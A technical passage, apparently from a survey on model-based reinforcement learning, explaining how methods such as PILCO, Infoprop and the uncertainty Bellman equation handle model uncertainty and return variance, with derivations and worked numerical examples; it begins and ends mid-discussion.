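PILCO, the Gaussian-process method from 2011, propagates a whole distribution without sampling. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) describe the procedure in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*. At each step PILCO keeps a Gaussian over the state $x_t$, with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The policy turns this into a joint Gaussian over state and action. Passing that through the Gaussian process gives a distribution over the change in state, $\Delta_t$, which usually has no simple form. PILCO computes its exact mean $\mu_\Delta$ and covariance $\Sigma_\Delta$, substitutes a Gaussian with the same two moments, and updates:

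$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \mu_\Delta, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \Sigma_\Delta + \mathrm{cov}[x_t,\Delta_t] + \mathrm{cov}[\Delta_t,x_t]$$

This is moment matching. For one coordinate, the variance of the change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{var}_f(\Delta \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{var}_{x}\big(\mathbb{E}_f[\Delta \mid x]\big)$$

where $f$ is the unknown dynamics function. The left term is the average one-step variance, which already combines noise with uncertainty about $f$. The right term is the spread of the mean prediction over all the states the robot might be in. Both go into $\Sigma_{t+1}$, and from then on PILCO cannot separate them.

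Deisenroth and colleagues write that PILCO builds on the idea of treating model uncertainty as noise, and contrast it with earlier work that sampled the model's parameters and so accounted for correlation over time. PILCO loses that correlation in the same way as TS1, and would give the drifting robot a variance of 1.0 after 20 steps. The Gaussian-process counterpart of TS∞ is to draw a whole function from the posterior and follow it. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares such path-based rollouts with moment matching on a simulated cart and pole.

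Moment matching lets PILCO differentiate the expected cost exactly with respect to the policy's parameters. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) credits it with smoother gradients and fewer local optima than methods that simulate individual rollouts. But every distribution has to be a Gaussian. After the first move of the two-step example, the agent is either at the halfway state or finished. If we code these as 1 and 0, the matched Gaussian has mean 0.65 and variance 0.2275, and about a third of its probability lies below 0 or above 1, where there are no states. In the tests by Chua and colleagues, moment matching was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on the simulated running robot.

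Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, apply the idea to a single step of a deep reinforcement learner. Their planner, MoCA, replaces the ensemble's mixture of predictions with one Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ is the average noise covariance plus the disagreement. It represents the value function as a weighted sum of Gaussian-shaped bumps with fixed centres $c_i$ and precision matrices $\Lambda_i$, and learns the weights $w_i$. The expected value of the next state then has a closed form:

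$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')] = \sum_i w_i\, |I+\Sigma\Lambda_i|^{-1/2} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-c_i)^\top \Lambda_i(I+\Sigma\Lambda_i)^{-1}(\mu-c_i)\Big)$$

The three-member ensemble from the previous section has mean prediction 1.3, average noise variance 0.15 and disagreement 0.087. Suppose the value function is a single Gaussian bump of height 100 and precision 10, centred on 1.3. A planner that uses only the mean prediction computes a value of 100. Including the noise lowers the expected value to 63, and including the disagreement as well lowers it to 54.5. A planner that includes both uncertainties uses only their sum.

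On a pendulum task with noisy observations, MoCA learned faster and scored higher over ten random seeds than versions that estimated the same expectation from 4 or 16 samples. About 68% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, as they should for a Gaussian. This checks only the total variance, not its division into parts. The experiments cover only two small tasks, and Sharma and Precup acknowledge that the number of bumps needed grows quickly with the dimension of the state. MoCA avoids long rollouts by querying its model only at states and actions that the agent has experienced, because an unrestricted planner can find places where the model's errors make returns look too high.

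### Model exploitation

That failure is called model exploitation. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express it as a gap between the expected return $\hat\eta(\pi)$ in the model and the expected return $\eta(\pi)$ in the environment:

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - C, \qquad C \propto \varepsilon \sum_{t=0}^{T}(t+1)\,\gamma^t$$

Here $T$ is the rollout length, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's worst one-step error in $\mathcal{E}$, the set of states and actions where the learner uses the model. The error is a total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the true dynamics and under the model. The factor $t+1$ counts the errors made so far, so the bound grows quickly with length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same worst-case error at every step, the bound is about 44 times larger for rollouts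 that reach step 100 than for those that stop at step 10.

The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short, but a policy trained on short rollouts may be short-sighted. Another remedy, suggested by the bound, is to shrink $\mathcal{E}$ to the region where the model is accurate. The learner can't measure accuracy directly, so it uses epistemic uncertainty as a stand-in.

### Infoprop

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, which uses the disagreement between ensemble members to correct a rollout and to decide when to end it. Infoprop treats each member's prediction as a noisy measurement of the true next-state distribution and combines these measurements.

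**Fuse the members.** If member $e$ of $E$ predicts mean $\mu_e$ and noise covariance $\Sigma_e$, the fused estimate is

$$\bar\Sigma = \Big(\tfrac1E\sum_e \Sigma_e^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\,\Big(\tfrac1E\sum_e \Sigma_e^{-1}\mu_e\Big)$$

The formula gives more weight to ensemble members that predict less noise. Adding their precisions, as one would for independent sensors, would shrink the variance as the ensemble size $E$ grows. The formula averages the precisions instead because the members have correlated errors of unknown size and $\bar\Sigma$ should estimate the environment's noise.

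**Measure the disagreement** around the fused mean:

$$\Sigma^\Delta = \tfrac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^\top$$

**Infer the environment's state.** Infoprop draws a next state $\hat s$ from a random member, as TS1 does. This sample contains both noise and disagreement. A Kalman update, the standard way to estimate a quantity from a noisy measurement, then gives a distribution over the state that the environment would have produced:

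$$K = \bar\Sigma(\bar\Sigma+\Sigma^\Delta)^{-1}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat s-\bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\Sigma = (I-K)\bar\Sigma$$

The rollout continues from a state drawn from this distribution.

**Add up the information loss and stop.** The entropy of the inferred state, for a state with $n$ coordinates rounded to bins of width $\Delta z_k$, is

$$H = \tfrac12\log_2\!\big((2\pi e)^n|\tilde\Sigma|\big) - \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2\Delta z_k$$

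The rollout ends if $H$ at any single step exceeds a threshold $\lambda_1$, or if the running total exceeds $\lambda_2$.

The three-member ensemble from earlier has means 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 and noise variances 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The fused mean is 1.26, the fused variance is 0.138 and the disagreement is 0.088, so $K = 0.61$. If the sampled state is 1.7, Infoprop pulls it back to a distribution with mean 1.53 and variance 0.054. Across many samples, the pulled-back means have variance 0.085, and adding 0.054 gives the fused variance of 0.138, up to rounding. TS1 would give the same predictions a variance of 0.237. With bins 0.1 wide, the information loss is about 3.3 bits. It would be 1.9 bits if the disagreement were ten times smaller.

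This assumes that, within $\mathcal{E}$, the members are unbiased on average and do not underestimate the noise. A further limitation of the formula is that the information loss stays small where the members predict very little noise, however much they disagree, because $\tilde\Sigma$ can never exceed $\bar\Sigma$.

The demonstration uses a one-dimensional random walk in which the state moves by a random action plus noise with standard deviation 0.01. Frauenknecht and colleagues ran 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps in the true environment, trained five deliberately tiny networks for four passes over the data, and then simulated 1,000 rollouts with the networks. The distribution of states quickly became much wider than the true one under TS1, but stayed only slightly wider under Infoprop.

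Infoprop removes the disagreement between models so that its rollouts resemble experience from the real environment, but estimating value variance requires keeping that disagreement. For the drifting robot, Infoprop would give a variance near 0.8 around a single estimate of the drift and omit the 4.0 that comes from not knowing the drift. It uses this uncertainty only to decide when to stop a rollout.

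### Benchmarks and a real robot

Frauenknecht and colleagues built Infoprop into a Dyna-style learner, which trains an ordinary model-free agent on simulated transitions. They set the thresholds separately for each state coordinate, using the model's information loss on real transitions. $\lambda_1$ is the 99th percentile of that loss, so a rollout ends at any step that loses more information than 99% of the real transitions. $\lambda_2$ is 100 times the 1st percentile, so a rollout can last 100 steps only if its average loss per step is about as low as in the best 1% of the data. A rollout that loses twice that much per step ends after 50.

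The learner was compared with two other Dyna-style methods on simulated robots, with five seeds each. It outperformed MBPO, which uses a fixed schedule of rollout lengths, and did as well as or better than MACURA, which adapts the length to one-step uncertainty. It needed a fraction of the environment steps that the model-free Soft Actor-Critic needed. On a one-legged hopping robot, its rollouts stayed consistent for up to 100 steps, compared with the 11 steps MBPO used and MACURA's cap of 10. On every robot except a four-legged one, its rollouts were much longer on average than those of the other two Dyna-style methods.

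More accurate simulated data did not always produce a better policy. Returns on a humanoid robot became unstable late in training, although the simulated states still matched the real ones. On the hopper, setting $\lambda_1$ more strictly, at the 97th percentile, gave the most accurate data but also the most unstable learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability to critics that overfit. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations inside the networks, made learning stable even at the strict setting, which supports their explanation.

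In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) applied the method to a real robot, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle that has to balance while it steers. Training began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot by joystick through an approximate model-predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the physics. The robot then learned from its own driving, with no physics simulator. It completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its peak performance after 11. It completed more than three times as many laps as the controller, averaged 0.5 metres per second against the controller's 0.15, and learned to slip deliberately through fast corners.

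This was a single training run on one track. The baseline is weak, since nobody had designed a controller for this race before and a person was steering by joystick. Subhasish and colleagues also ran no version without Infoprop, so the result shows that the whole system works on a real robot but not how much of its success comes from how it handles uncertainty.

### When disagreement stops tracking error

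All these methods rely on disagreement rising when a rollout goes wrong. It often does when the model predicts physical quantities such as joint angles. Agents that learn from camera images usually compress the images into a latent vector and predict how that vector changes. Dreamer, a widely used family of such agents, does this with a recurrent state-space model. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests whether disagreement still tracks error when the model predicts latent vectors.

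The experiments used agents trained on four simulated control tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move), with five seeds per task and a million environment steps per run. They covered both a Gaussian version of the latent model and one with discrete categories. An ensemble of five networks was trained beside each model to predict the next latent state. Each run generated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting points, and the ten states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest became new starting points. Ten imagined rollouts from each of these gave 500 rollouts per task and type of start across the five seeds.

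To measure the true error, they trained a decoder that translates latent states into body positions. They then replayed each imagined sequence of actions in the real simulator and compared the resulting positions with the decoded ones. Adding the decoder barely changed the agents' performance.

From familiar starts, the true error grew over the rollout while disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts, although the error kept accumulating. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the latent model draws the rollout back towards regions that are common in its training data. Low disagreement there correctly reflects that the ensemble can predict the next step from those regions, but the real robot is in a different state.

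In comparisons over 5,000 rollouts per task, the imagined rollouts also systematically overestimated rewards. Rollouts that received fresh observations at every step predicted rewards accurately. A trained agent performs well in most of the regions familiar to it, so a rollout that drifts into them is likely to overestimate reward. A penalty on disagreement would miss this model exploitation.

The evidence for the attractor is weaker. It rests on two-dimensional projections of the best run for each task, which Berger and colleagues call observations rather than definitive findings. Some of the fall in disagreement from unfamiliar starts is also to be expected, because they chose those starts for their extreme disagreement. The familiar starts are more convincing, because the error grew there and disagreement gave no warning. Adding up disagreement along the rollout, as Infoprop does with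 information loss, wouldn't help in that case. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix it.

### Stopping rollouts while the model is still training

Uncertainty can also limit rollouts while the learner is fitting the dynamics model. Recurrent models often train on their own multi-step predictions to stay accurate over long horizons, but early in training the later steps are mostly error. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, end each training rollout once the disagreement among five prediction heads passes a threshold. They set the threshold to the typical disagreement at the second predicted step after a warm-up, and always allow at least four steps. They trained offline on about six million recorded transitions from a simulated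 ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Simulated steps used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Ended by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The errors are in normalized units, averaged over three seeds. The last column gives the number of steps each scheme needed to match the accuracy of training on 32 steps. Truncation reduced that number by 72% and had the lowest error over long forecasts, while always training on 8 steps was best over short ones. The speedup also appeared on a second simulated robot.

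Zymla and colleagues then recorded the rollout lengths from the truncated runs and replayed them with the uncertainty check switched off. The resulting models were as accurate as the truncated ones, to within the variation between seeds. The gain therefore comes from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them, and the disagreement is a way to find a good schedule without manual tuning. They saw no clear difference between a policy trained with the truncated model and one trained with the 32-step model.

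## The variance of the return, by recursion and by simulation

For a model with finitely many states, solving a recursion similar to the Bellman equation gives the exact return variance without simulation. Larger models require rollouts. Rollouts can also separate the return variance from the value variance, but the obvious method overstates the value variance, often by a lot.

### Sobel's recursion

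Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived the recursion for a fixed policy in a known MDP. Let $G(s)$ be the return from state $s$ and $\sigma^2(s)$ its variance. One step later the agent has a reward $r$ and stands in some next state $s'$, so

$$G(s) = r + \gamma\, G(s')$$

The law of total variance applies here with the next state in the role that the model played before. Once $s'$ is known, the only randomness left is in $\gamma G(s')$, which has variance $\gamma^2\sigma^2(s')$. The expected return given $s'$ is $r+\gamma V(s')$, and this differs from one next state to another. Adding the two parts gives

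$$\sigma^2(s) = \underbrace{\gamma^2 \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,\sigma^2(s')}_{\text{expected later variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)}_{\text{variance from the next step}}$$

If the reward doesn't depend on what happens next, it drops out of the last term, which becomes $\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V(s'))$. Sobel's proof expands the mean square of the return. He credits the shorter proof, which uses the law of total variance, to Daniel Heyman.

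In the mean model of the two-step example, $\delta=0.65$, $\beta=0.45$ and there is no discounting. The calculation starts at the end of the episode and works backwards:

| State | Expected later variance | Variance from the next step | Return variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0 | 100² × 0.45 × 0.55 = 2,475 | 2,475 |
| Start | 0.65 × 2,475 = 1,609 | 45² × 0.65 × 0.35 = 461 | 2,069 |

The 45 in the bottom row is the value of the halfway state. Most of the variance of the return from the start state comes from the prize draw, one step after the halfway state.

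When an episode can return to the same state, the recursion has no last step to start from, so the computer solves one set of linear equations for the values and another for the variances. In Sobel's numerical example, $\gamma=0.5$ and the agent can wait in a state, with no reward, for a 20% chance per step of reaching a state worth 20. Waiting is worth 10/3. The next step contributes a variance of 11.1, and the chance of still waiting after that step raises the total to $11.1/(1-0.25\times0.8)=13.9$. The agent could instead take a guaranteed income worth 3, so waiting earns a third of a point more on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

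*Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) proves that the variance of the return is itself a value in the same Markov chain, with a different reward and the discount factor squared. Any program that evaluates policies can therefore compute it. Because the discount factor is squared, the variance depends on fewer future steps than the value does, roughly 50 instead of 100 when $\gamma=0.99$.

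Theorists use the recursion to work out how much data an agent needs, because the error in an estimated value depends on the discounted sum of the one-step standard deviations. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. Values then lie between 0 and 100, so the standard deviation of the next state's value is at most 50. The discount weights add up to 100, so this bound alone would allow the sum to reach 5,000. But the return also lies between 0 and 100, which limits its variance, and the recursion divides that variance among the steps. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses this to lower the limit on the sum to about 1,425.

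An agent without a model can learn the return variance from experience, but not easily from the recursion above, which contains squared values. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) builds on other equations of Sobel's, for the mean square of the return, $m(s)=\mathbb{E}[G(s)^2]$. Without discounting, and with a reward that depends only on the state,

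$$m(s) = r^2 + 2r\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s)V(s') + \sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s)\,m(s')$$

This is linear in $V$ and $m$, so the agent can learn both by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. The variance is then $m - V^2$. In the mean model that is $2{,}925 - 29.25^2 = 2{,}069$, as before. An error of 1 in the learned value would change this variance by about 58, nearly four times the value variance.

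### Why the mean model gets the total right, and when it doesn't

The 2,069 at the start equals the total variance from the first section, which included uncertainty about the model. The two are equal because $\delta$ and $\beta$ are independent and an episode of the two-step example uses each unknown probability at most once. Every possible episode therefore has the same probability in the mean model as it has on average across the posterior, so the returns have the same distribution.

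Now suppose the agent can return to the halfway state and draw again, with the same unknown $\beta$ each time. The chance of winning twice in a row is the average of $\beta^2$, or 0.205, but the mean model gives $0.45^2=0.2025$. One win is evidence that $\beta$ is 0.5, which makes another win more likely, and the mean model has no way to represent this. The discrepancy grows with the number of draws:

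| Draws from the halfway state | Variance in the mean model | True total variance | Of which epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,475 | 2,475 | 25 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 247,500 | 495,000 | 250,000 |

After 100 draws, the mean model leaves out half the variance. This half comes from uncertainty about $\beta$, whose effect on the variance grows with the square of the number of draws, as the effect of the unknown drift does in the robot example.

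If the length of the episode is also uncertain, the mean model can get even the mean return wrong. For example, suppose a task pays 1 per step and continues after each step with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.9, equally likely. The two possible values are 5 and 10, which average 7.5. The mean model continues with probability 0.85 and gives a value of 6.67.

### Nested simulation

Simulation can estimate both parts of the variance whether or not states recur, provided that each rollout keeps one model from beginning to end. The procedure has two levels:

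1. Draw $N$ models from the posterior.
2. Run $M$ rollouts of the policy in each, and record the average return $\bar G_i$ and the sample variance $s_i^2$ of the returns in model $i$.
3. Average the $s_i^2$. The result, $W$, is the spread within models and estimates the average return variance.
4. Take the sample variance of the $\bar G_i$. The result, $B$, is the spread between models.

It is tempting to read $B$ as the value variance, but it is too large. An average over $M$ rollouts is not the value $V_i$ itself. It is $V_i$ plus an error with variance $\sigma_i^2/M$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the return variance in that model. The error averages zero in every model, so it doesn't covary with $V_i$, and the two variances add:

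$$\mathbb{E}[B] = \mathrm{Var}(V_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{M}$$

The bias is the average return variance divided by the number of rollouts per model. More models don't reduce it. In the two-step example, where the value variance is 15.69 and the average return variance 2,053.75, it is severe:

| Rollouts per model | Expected spread between models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 221 |
| 100 | 36.2 |
| 1,000 | 17.7 |
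| 10,000 | 15.9 |

Since $W$ estimates the average return variance, the corrected estimate is $B - W/M$, which is unbiased for any $M$ of at least 2. It can be negative. In the example, this happens about one time in six with 10 models and 100 rollouts in each.

*Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) treats the same problem in general form. A Sobol' index is the share of a simulation's output variance that one of its inputs accounts for. If that input is the model, the index in the first section's two-step example is 0.76%. Zhang and Chen find that the uncorrected estimate needs both more models and more rollouts per model as the budget grows, and that cutting its typical error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many simulation runs. With a correction they credit to Sun and colleagues, the number of rollouts per model can stay fixed, and the same improvement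 takes 100 times as many runs.

Even so, simulation needs many episodes when most of the variance in the return comes from chance. In the two-step example, 100,000 simulated episodes (100 rollouts in each of 1,000 models) give a corrected estimate with a standard error of about 1.5, a tenth of the true value. Solving the Bellman equation exactly in only 100 sampled models is about as accurate, so simulation makes sense only when the models are too large to solve.

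A popular shortcut runs two rollouts per model and takes the covariance between the first return and the second across models. The two returns are independent given the model, so their covariance is the variance of the value. Zhang and Chen warn that the standard version does poorly when the index is small, and in the example it is only 0.76%. The shortcut would need about 3.5 million episodes there to reach the same standard error of 1.5. At about 130 rollouts per model, which is close to the best choice in the example, chance and uncertainty about the model contribute equally to the spread of the averages.

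An ensemble of dynamics networks is also limited by its size, because each network provides only one model. With five models drawn from the two-step posterior, the standard error would be about 8, half the quantity being estimated, even with unlimited rollouts from each model.

### Learning the whole return distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a critic to predict the entire distribution of the return. The critic's output for a state and action, written $Z(s,a)$, is a random quantity that should satisfy

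$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

where the symbol means that the two sides have the same distribution. This is the first equation of Sobel's derivation again, but the learner keeps everything in it and not just the mean and variance. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos gave the approach its modern form in 2017 with C51, which divides the range of possible returns into bins and learns a probability for each. Later methods learn a set of quantiles, or use a generative model that can represent any shape.

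In the two-step example with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, the return is 100 with probability 0.35 and 0 otherwise. More data doesn't shrink this spread, because the spread is what the data are used to estimate.

The predicted distribution can be narrow even when epistemic uncertainty is high. After three episodes, there is a 32% chance that the agent has won all of them or none, and a critic fitted to those outcomes would predict a return with no variance. Several methods therefore train ensembles of distributional critics, though Valdettaro and Faisal found that the results were mixed.

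### Acting on the return variance

The oldest use of return variance is to penalise it, by choosing the policy that maximises the mean return minus a multiple of its variance or standard deviation. Sobel showed that this is awkward because variance lacks a monotonicity property that the usual algorithms for finding good policies rely on. The property is that if one plan's values are at least as high as another's from every state, they still are when the same first step is added to both plans. In his counterexample, two plans both have zero variance from every state, but in one state the first plan is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. Suppose both plans now begin with the same random action, which leads either to that state or to a state worth 2 under both plans. The possible returns are then 1 and 2 for the first plan and 0 and 2 for the second, so the second has four times the variance.

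Earlier methods that penalise the variance train an extra critic to estimate it. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the instability of the ordinary critic's value estimates, measured either by how far each estimate is from its running average or by the disagreement among ten copies of the critic, each trained on a random half of the transitions.

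The first test is a 12-by-12 grid with a frozen patch in the middle, where rewards are random but have the same mean as elsewhere. An agent that maximizes only the mean return has no reason to avoid the patch. The version based on wandering estimates learned to avoid it, and cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500 with little change in the mean. In a continuous version of the task, the variance fell by 40–50%.

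A second test used a simulator of a production line for superconducting wire, fitted to 58,240 sensor readings. The standard deviation of the return fell from 6.78 to 2.52, and the average current that the wire could carry fell by 6.3%. Panda and colleagues chose the formula for the simulator's noise, with more noise near the limits of the heater settings, so the result shows that the agent can find and avoid noise of that form but is not evidence about a working factory.

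The method penalises only a proxy for return variance, the disagreement among copies, which Panda and colleagues describe as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It was the less reliable of the two in the wire simulator, where a small penalty raised the standard deviation of the return. Their convergence proof requires the penalty to be bounded but not accurate, and they acknowledge that the resulting policy may differ from the one that the true variance would select. The proxy probably works because noisy rewards keep the estimates moving. If the learning rate stays at 0.1, an estimate of an average keeps fluctuating, with about a twentieth of the variance of the data. If the learning rate decays towards zero, as the proof assumes, the fluctuations die out but the return variance does not change.

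*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) uses the randomness of the next step to correct overestimation. A policy trained to maximise a critic's predictions tends to find actions that the critic overrates. The common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower prediction, which treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Özalp's algorithm, STAC, has one critic that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and it replaces every prediction by $\mu-\beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ here sets the degree of pessimism. The $\sigma$ covers only the next step, so it leaves out the expected later variance in Sobel's recursion. At the start of the two-step example, it would be based on a variance of 461 rather than the full 2,069.

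Pessimism still accumulates, because each target contains the pessimistic prediction for the next state. In the mean model with $\beta=0.25$, the prediction for the halfway state falls from 45 to 32.6, and the prediction for the start state falls from 29.25 to 17.3.

Özalp ran STAC on nine simulated control tasks with five seeds each. STAC had the best final score on four tasks, and on eight it beat a version with two critics and no variance penalty, which Özalp takes as evidence that aleatoric pessimism is the better remedy. But the best $\beta$ varied widely between tasks, and the comparison used the best one for each. On a hopping robot the score rose from 1,132 with no pessimism to 3,364 at $\beta=0.5$, while on a lunar lander it fell from 266 to −78. Six of the nine tasks have deterministic physics, so the spread that STAC penalises there comes from the policy's own randomness and from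 a critic and policy that keep changing during training. More training could reduce some of that spread.

*Value Flows* instead uses return variance to weight its training data. The method learns to turn random noise into samples of the return, and it estimates the variance from how much a small change in the noise changes the output. A transition with high variance gets up to twice the training weight of one with zero variance. The justification is that a wide distribution has more detail to learn than a narrow one. If the goal were to estimate an average, noisy data would get less weight.

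Across 62 offline benchmark tasks, the average success rate was 1.3 times that of earlier methods. The gain was very uneven. On one family of puzzles the method solved 87% against 30% for the best alternative, but on a set of robot-hand tasks it scored 50 against 59. In an ablation on two tasks, a well-chosen weighting raised the success rate by 60%. On one of those tasks, a separate training loss that stabilises the learned distribution mattered more, improving performance 2.6-fold. An offline learner would also benefit from knowing which actions its dataset barely covers, but the estimated variance doesn't show this. The method's developers list separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty as an unsolved problem.

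## Upper bounds on the variance of a value estimate

An agent can estimate the variance of a value without simulating thousands of episodes by starting from its uncertainty, at each state, about the next reward and the next transition. These one-step uncertainties are hard to combine over an episode because an error in one transition probability changes the value of every state from which that transition can be reached. Researchers first combined them using an approximation for small errors. They later found a recursion whose solution, under certain assumptions, is an upper bound on the value variance.

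### Errors in a catalogue company's forecasts

A mail-order company decides every two or three weeks which customers to send its next catalogue. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, modelled this decision as an MDP with 64 states, which record how recently and how often a customer has bought and at what average price. They estimated the transition probabilities and rewards from the company's records and computed the value of its existing policy, the expected discounted profit per customer.

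To see how far off such an estimate can be, they split 1.72 million customers into 250 groups and computed the value separately for each. The full data gave $28.54. The 250 estimates had a standard deviation of $0.97 and a 95% interval from $26.59 to $30.49, although each used about 657,000 observations. Chance variation averages out over the company's many customers, so its main concern is error in the model.

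A company normally has only one dataset, so Mannor and colleagues derived a formula that needs no splitting:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V(s)\big) \approx \sum_x d(s,x)^2\, w(x)$$

Here $\hat V$ is the estimated value and $d(s,x)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $x$ starting from $s$. The term $w(x)$ is the variance caused by errors in the estimated rewards and transitions at $x$ alone, with the values of the next states held fixed. The derivation treats the true model as fixed and the data as random, but a Bayesian version gives nearly the same formulas.

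In the two-step example, the effect of an error in $\delta$ is proportional to the value of the halfway state, which is 45 on average, so $w$ at the start is $45^2 \times 0.0025 = 5.06$. At the halfway state, $w$ is $100^2 \times 0.0025 = 25$. The agent reaches the halfway state with probability 0.65, so the formula gives $5.06 + 0.65^2 \times 25 = 15.6$. The exact value variance is 15.7. The difference of 0.06 comes from the product of the errors in $\delta$ and $\beta$, which the approximation drops.

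Estimated values are also biased, because the value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of observations, while the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so with plenty of data the bias is smaller than the standard deviation. In the catalogue data, with a discount factor of 0.98, the bias was 0.4% of the value and the standard deviation was 3.3%. With a discount factor of 0.996, they were 2.4% and 5.3%.

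The formula applies only to a policy fixed in advance. Suppose two actions both earn zero on average, and the agent's estimate of each has a standard error of 0.1. The higher estimate averages 0.056, so an agent that picks the action with that estimate will, on average, overestimate its return by 0.056. Mannor and colleagues suggest choosing the policy on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other half. This removes the bias from the evaluation, but the chosen policy may still not be the best.

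### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Mannor and colleagues' formula needs the expected number of visits from every state to every other, which is impractical in large problems. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) instead derives a recursion that an agent can learn in the same way as it learns values.

They assume that episodes last at most $H$ steps and that no state can occur twice in an episode. They also assume that mean rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, so no value can exceed $Q_{\max} = H R_{\max}$ in size. Let $\hat r$ and $\hat p$ be the mean rewards and transition probabilities of a model drawn from the posterior, and $\hat Q$ the policy's action value in that model. Then

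$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

The variance of the left side across models is the variance of $\hat r$ plus the variance of the sum, because the posterior treats rewards and transitions as independent. The sum is awkward, since both $\hat p$ and $\hat Q$ are uncertain. Let $\bar p$ be the transition probability in the mean model. The products $\pi \bar p$ add up to one, so they can serve as weights, and the variance of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the variances:

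$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{s',a'} \pi\,\hat p\,\hat Q\Big) \le \sum_{s',a'} \pi\,\bar p\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p\,\hat Q)}{\bar p^{\,2}}$$

The value of the next state depends only on what happens later in the episode, so $\hat p$ and $\hat Q$ are independent. The variance of their product is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p\,\hat Q) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat Q^2] + \bar p^{\,2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q) \le Q_{\max}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) + \bar p^{\,2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q)$$

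Substituting this gives an inequality between the value variance now and one step later:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat Q(s,a) \le \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar p(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathrm{Var}\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\,\hat r(s,a) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat p(s' \mid s,a)}{\bar p(s' \mid s,a)}$$

The term $\nu$ is the local uncertainty, which the agent can compute from its posterior at one state and action. Replacing the inequality by an equality defines the uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE):

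$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar p(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s',a')$$

The proof that $u$ is an upper bound works backwards from the end of the episode, where both $u$ and the value variance are zero. If $u$ is at least as large as the value variance at every state one step later, then replacing the variance with $u$ on the right-hand side cannot make that side smaller, because the weights $\pi\bar p$ are never negative. So $u$ is at least as large as the value variance at the current step too.

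The UBE has the same form as a Bellman equation in the mean model, with $\nu$ as the reward. Sobel's recursion for the return variance also has this form, but its one-step term measures aleatoric uncertainty and does not vanish with more data. With discounting, both recursions multiply the next state's term by $\gamma^2$.

In the two-step example, the largest possible value is 100. At the halfway state, the agent wins with mean probability 0.45 and loses with mean probability 0.55, both with variance 0.0025. The local uncertainty is therefore

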